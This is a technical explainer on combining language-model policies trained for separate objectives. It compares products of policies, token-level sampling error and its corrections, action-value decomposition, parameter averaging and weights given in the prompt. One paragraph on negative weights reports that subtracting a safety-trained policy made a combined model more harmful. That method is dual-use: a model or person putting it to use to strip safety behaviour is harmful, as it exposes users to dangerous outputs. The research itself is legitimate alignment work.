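Suppose the reference policy favours short answers and makes the long drain answer x a quarter as likely as the short answer y. With β at 1, the helpfulness policy makes x as likely as y, the brevity policy an eighth as likely and the safety policy a quarter as likely. With a weight of one third each, the product makes x 0.31 times as likely as y. If the developer then deletes the safety policy and keeps the other two weights at one third, x becomes 0.50 times as likely as y, even though the safety source rated the two answers equally. This happens because the exponent on the reference policy falls from 1 to two-thirds, so its bias toward short answers has less effect on the product.

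Raising the remaining weights to a half each restores the reference policy but stretches the reward gaps, as it does with a weighted sum of rewards. The ratio becomes 0.35. To change nothing else, the developer should give the deleted policy's weight to the reference policy, which keeps the ratio at 0.31. This works because the reference policy is the best policy for a source that is indifferent to everything. A new objective should likewise take its weight from the reference policy. In general, the developer should use

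π_ref(x) × (π₁(x) / π_ref(x))^w₁ × (π₂(x) / π_ref(x))^w₂ × …

which is right for any weights. With three objectives at a weight of 1 each, the reference policy's total exponent from the policies and this correction is still 1.

Weights can be negative, which steers the model toward the opposite of an objective. Shi and colleagues combined a policy trained for better answers with one trained for safer answers, using weights of 5 and −4. The combination scored −14.88 on harmlessness, compared with −8.26 for the first policy alone. So a person who can run a safety-trained policy alongside another one can use the safety-trained policy to make the combined model more dangerous.

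### Whole answers and single tokens

The formula multiplies the probabilities of whole answers. Sampling from that product directly would require summing over every possible answer, so MOD multiplies the policies' next-token probabilities, picks a token and repeats. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut may worsen the results.

For example, suppose an answer starts with token a or token b, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. After a, there are two equally likely endings, which two sources score (2, 0) and (0, 2). After b, the ending always scores (1, 1). If each source has weight 1/2, every answer has a combined reward of 1, so at β = 1 the exact policy chooses token a with probability 1/2.

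The first source's policy favours a because a can lead to the ending that source scores 2. Its odds for a over b are the average of e² and 1, divided by e, which is 1.54. The second source's policy has the same odds because of the other ending. The token-level product therefore also favours a by 1.54 to 1 and picks it 61 per cent of the time, even though only one of the two endings can follow.

Kurennoy and colleagues give the missing factor. The exact probability of a token is proportional to the token-level product times

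F = the sum, over all continuations, of the weighted product of the policies' probabilities for that continuation

F is 1 if the policies agree about what should follow and smaller if they disagree. Here F is 1 for b and 0.65 for a, and 1.54 × 0.65 ≈ 1.

Since F depends on every policy in the mix, a source that is indifferent between two answers can change their relative probability. Suppose the drain answers x and z begin with the same word and y begins with a different one. The reference policy gives all three answers equal probability, β is 1 and each source has a weight of one third. Multiplying whole answers makes x 1.26 times as likely as y, with either the safety policy or the reference policy in its place. Multiplying token by token makes x 1.46 times as likely as y with the safety policy and 1.29 times as likely without it. The safety policy differs from the others in how likely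 it makes z after the shared first word, and the token-level rule doesn't account for this difference when it sets the probability of that word.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a large difference between the two products in GPT-2, a real but old model. They prompted it with "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to find people who were both. They compared the scores of 200 completions with the model's probabilities after a prompt that asked directly for someone who was both. The whole-answer product had a correlation of 0.96 with those probabilities, and the token-level product only 0.09. The token-level product overrated vague completions such as "a great guy", which start with words that are likely after either prompt, and underrated "Carl Sagan".

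### The same problem in action values

Researchers found this problem much earlier in agents that learn a separate set of action values (estimates of future reward) for each objective, as the simulated traffic light does. Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that adding these values together leads to suboptimal behaviour if each set is learned by Q-learning, which calculates the values as if that set's objective alone will determine every later action.

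*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agent can get stuck. Suppose the agent can wait or go to either of two goals, each one step away, and reaching a goal ends the task. Each objective gives its own goal a value of 1 and the other goal a value of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to either goal has a total value of 1. Waiting has a value of 0.9 for each objective, because each value is calculated as if the agent will go to that objective's goal on the next step. The total for waiting is therefore 1.8, so the agent waits forever. Making its choices slightly random wouldn't help, because the values are wrong.

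The remedy is to calculate each objective's values for the combined policy the agent follows. Russell and Zimdars get the optimal policy this way with the Sarsa algorithm, and Laroche and colleagues prove a similar result when every learner sees the agent's full situation. But each objective's values then depend on all the objectives and their weights, so if the developer adds, drops or reweights one, the old values are no longer correct for any of them.

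A compromise is to calculate all the values for one fixed policy, such as random behaviour. These values add up correctly whatever the weights, but they are poor estimates for actions that are good only if sensible choices follow. Laroche and colleagues found that in a Pac-Man-like game, an agent using these values avoided ghosts too strongly to collect the fruit near them.

A developer who combines language models' values instead of their policies faces the same choice. *MAVIS* (2025) uses a value model for each objective, adds their outputs using the user's weights, and adjusts the probabilities of the most likely next tokens accordingly. Values calculated for each objective's own best policy would overrate token a in the example above, and those calculated for a particular mix would no longer be accurate if the mix changed.

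### Correcting the token-level product

A developer can keep the separate policies and correct the sampling. Kurennoy and colleagues study a method that generates several complete answers with the token-level product and records how much the policies disagreed at each token. The method starts with the first answer and considers the others in turn, always switching to an answer with less total disagreement than the current one and sometimes to one with more. In the example with tokens a and b, considering a second answer lowers the chance of a from 61 to 52 per cent.

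They tested this on school mathematics with two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained for accuracy and one for brevity. With equal weights, the token-level product's KL divergence from the exact product averaged 0.0013 over continuations of up to four tokens, where they could calculate it on a restricted vocabulary. Over full answers it was at least 1.6, so the error seems to grow with length. Using 17 candidates raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and shortened answers by 16 to 42 tokens. A majority vote among the same candidates was even more accurate but returned longer answers.

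The correction did less well when the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. It raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness, and the weighted score fell at two of the three weightings tested. The guarantee covers the reward minus the KL penalty, and only for perfectly trained policies, so a lower score doesn't contradict the theory. But more faithful sampling doesn't necessarily give the developer better answers.

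Chan and colleagues correct the product earlier, by generating several partial answers at once and copying the promising ones. Across several tasks, answers from products tended to be more accurate when the sampling was closer to the exact product. However, the researchers combined different prompts and models rather than policies trained on separate rewards.

Both corrections multiply the amount of text to generate. They may be impractical for very long answers, since Kurennoy and colleagues give an example in which the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length.

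### Averaging parameters

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed averaging the policies' parameters instead. If θᵢ is the list of parameters of the policy trained on reward i, the combined model's parameters are λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, where the weights λᵢ sum to one. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model.

Networks are not linear, so there is no general reason why the average should behave like a compromise. The method relies on an assumption called linear mode connectivity:

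Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + λ₂Rₖ(θ₂) + …

The averaged network should score at least as well on every reward as the separate networks do on average. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds in a simplified setting where the parameters stay close together. That assumption is plausible if all the policies start from the same pretrained model and change little, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

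Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model supported the assumption. They compared the averaged networks with policies retrained for each set of weights. The score was the area between the achieved trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news summaries, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining 0.340. On Reddit summaries, averaging scored 1.176 and retraining 1.186.

Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no average of the parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward, and that even when one does, its weights may differ from those the developer chose for the rewards. They also point out that an attention layer multiplies two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the original and reversed copies equally sets both matrices to zero, which destroys the layer. If training changes only a final linear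 layer, averaging parameters is identical to multiplying next-token probabilities, so it has the same token-level error.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, MOD usually did better than averaging. With three equally weighted objectives, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher. However, it did worse than retraining when balancing harmlessness and humour.

They also used MOD to combine three models that differed in size and training, a case the exact formula doesn't cover. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination solved 45 per cent of coding problems, compared with 42 per cent for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights it solved only 22 per cent, fewer than any of the three models on its own.

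### One policy that takes the weights as input

A third approach trains a single policy to follow whatever weights appear in its prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents one version, called MO-ODPO. For each training prompt, the method draws random weights, writes them at the start of the prompt and samples two answers. Separate reward models score both answers, and a DPO step makes the one with the higher weighted total more likely.

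This avoids the token-level problem, because the same weights apply to every token of an answer during training. But the policy has to learn how its behaviour should change with the weights, and it can only follow objectives it was trained on.

| Method | Models to train | Cost of an answer | To drop an objective | To add an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the weighted reward | One per set of weights | One model | Retrain | Retrain |
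| Product of policies | One per objective | Every policy at every token | Give its weight to the reference policy | Train one more policy |
| Averaged parameters | One per objective | One model, after averaging | Give its weight to the reference parameters | Train one more policy from the same start |
| Weights in the prompt | One | One model | Set its weight to zero | Retrain |

In MO-ODPO the weights always sum to one, so setting one to zero also raises the others.

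Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on PaLM 2 models, with two objectives for dialogue and two for summaries, and gave each method similar compute. MO-ODPO achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups and two other methods that put the objectives in the prompt. Averaging policies each trained with online DPO reached the highest score on each single objective, but gave worse trade-offs when balancing the two. Each of those policies did poorly on the objective it hadn't trained on, and the averaged policies kept some of that weakness.

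These results may depend on having only two objectives. Gupta and colleagues rounded weights to the nearest tenth, which gives 11 combinations for two objectives but 1,001 for five, so a single policy would be trained on each combination much less often. They also didn't include products of policies in the comparison.
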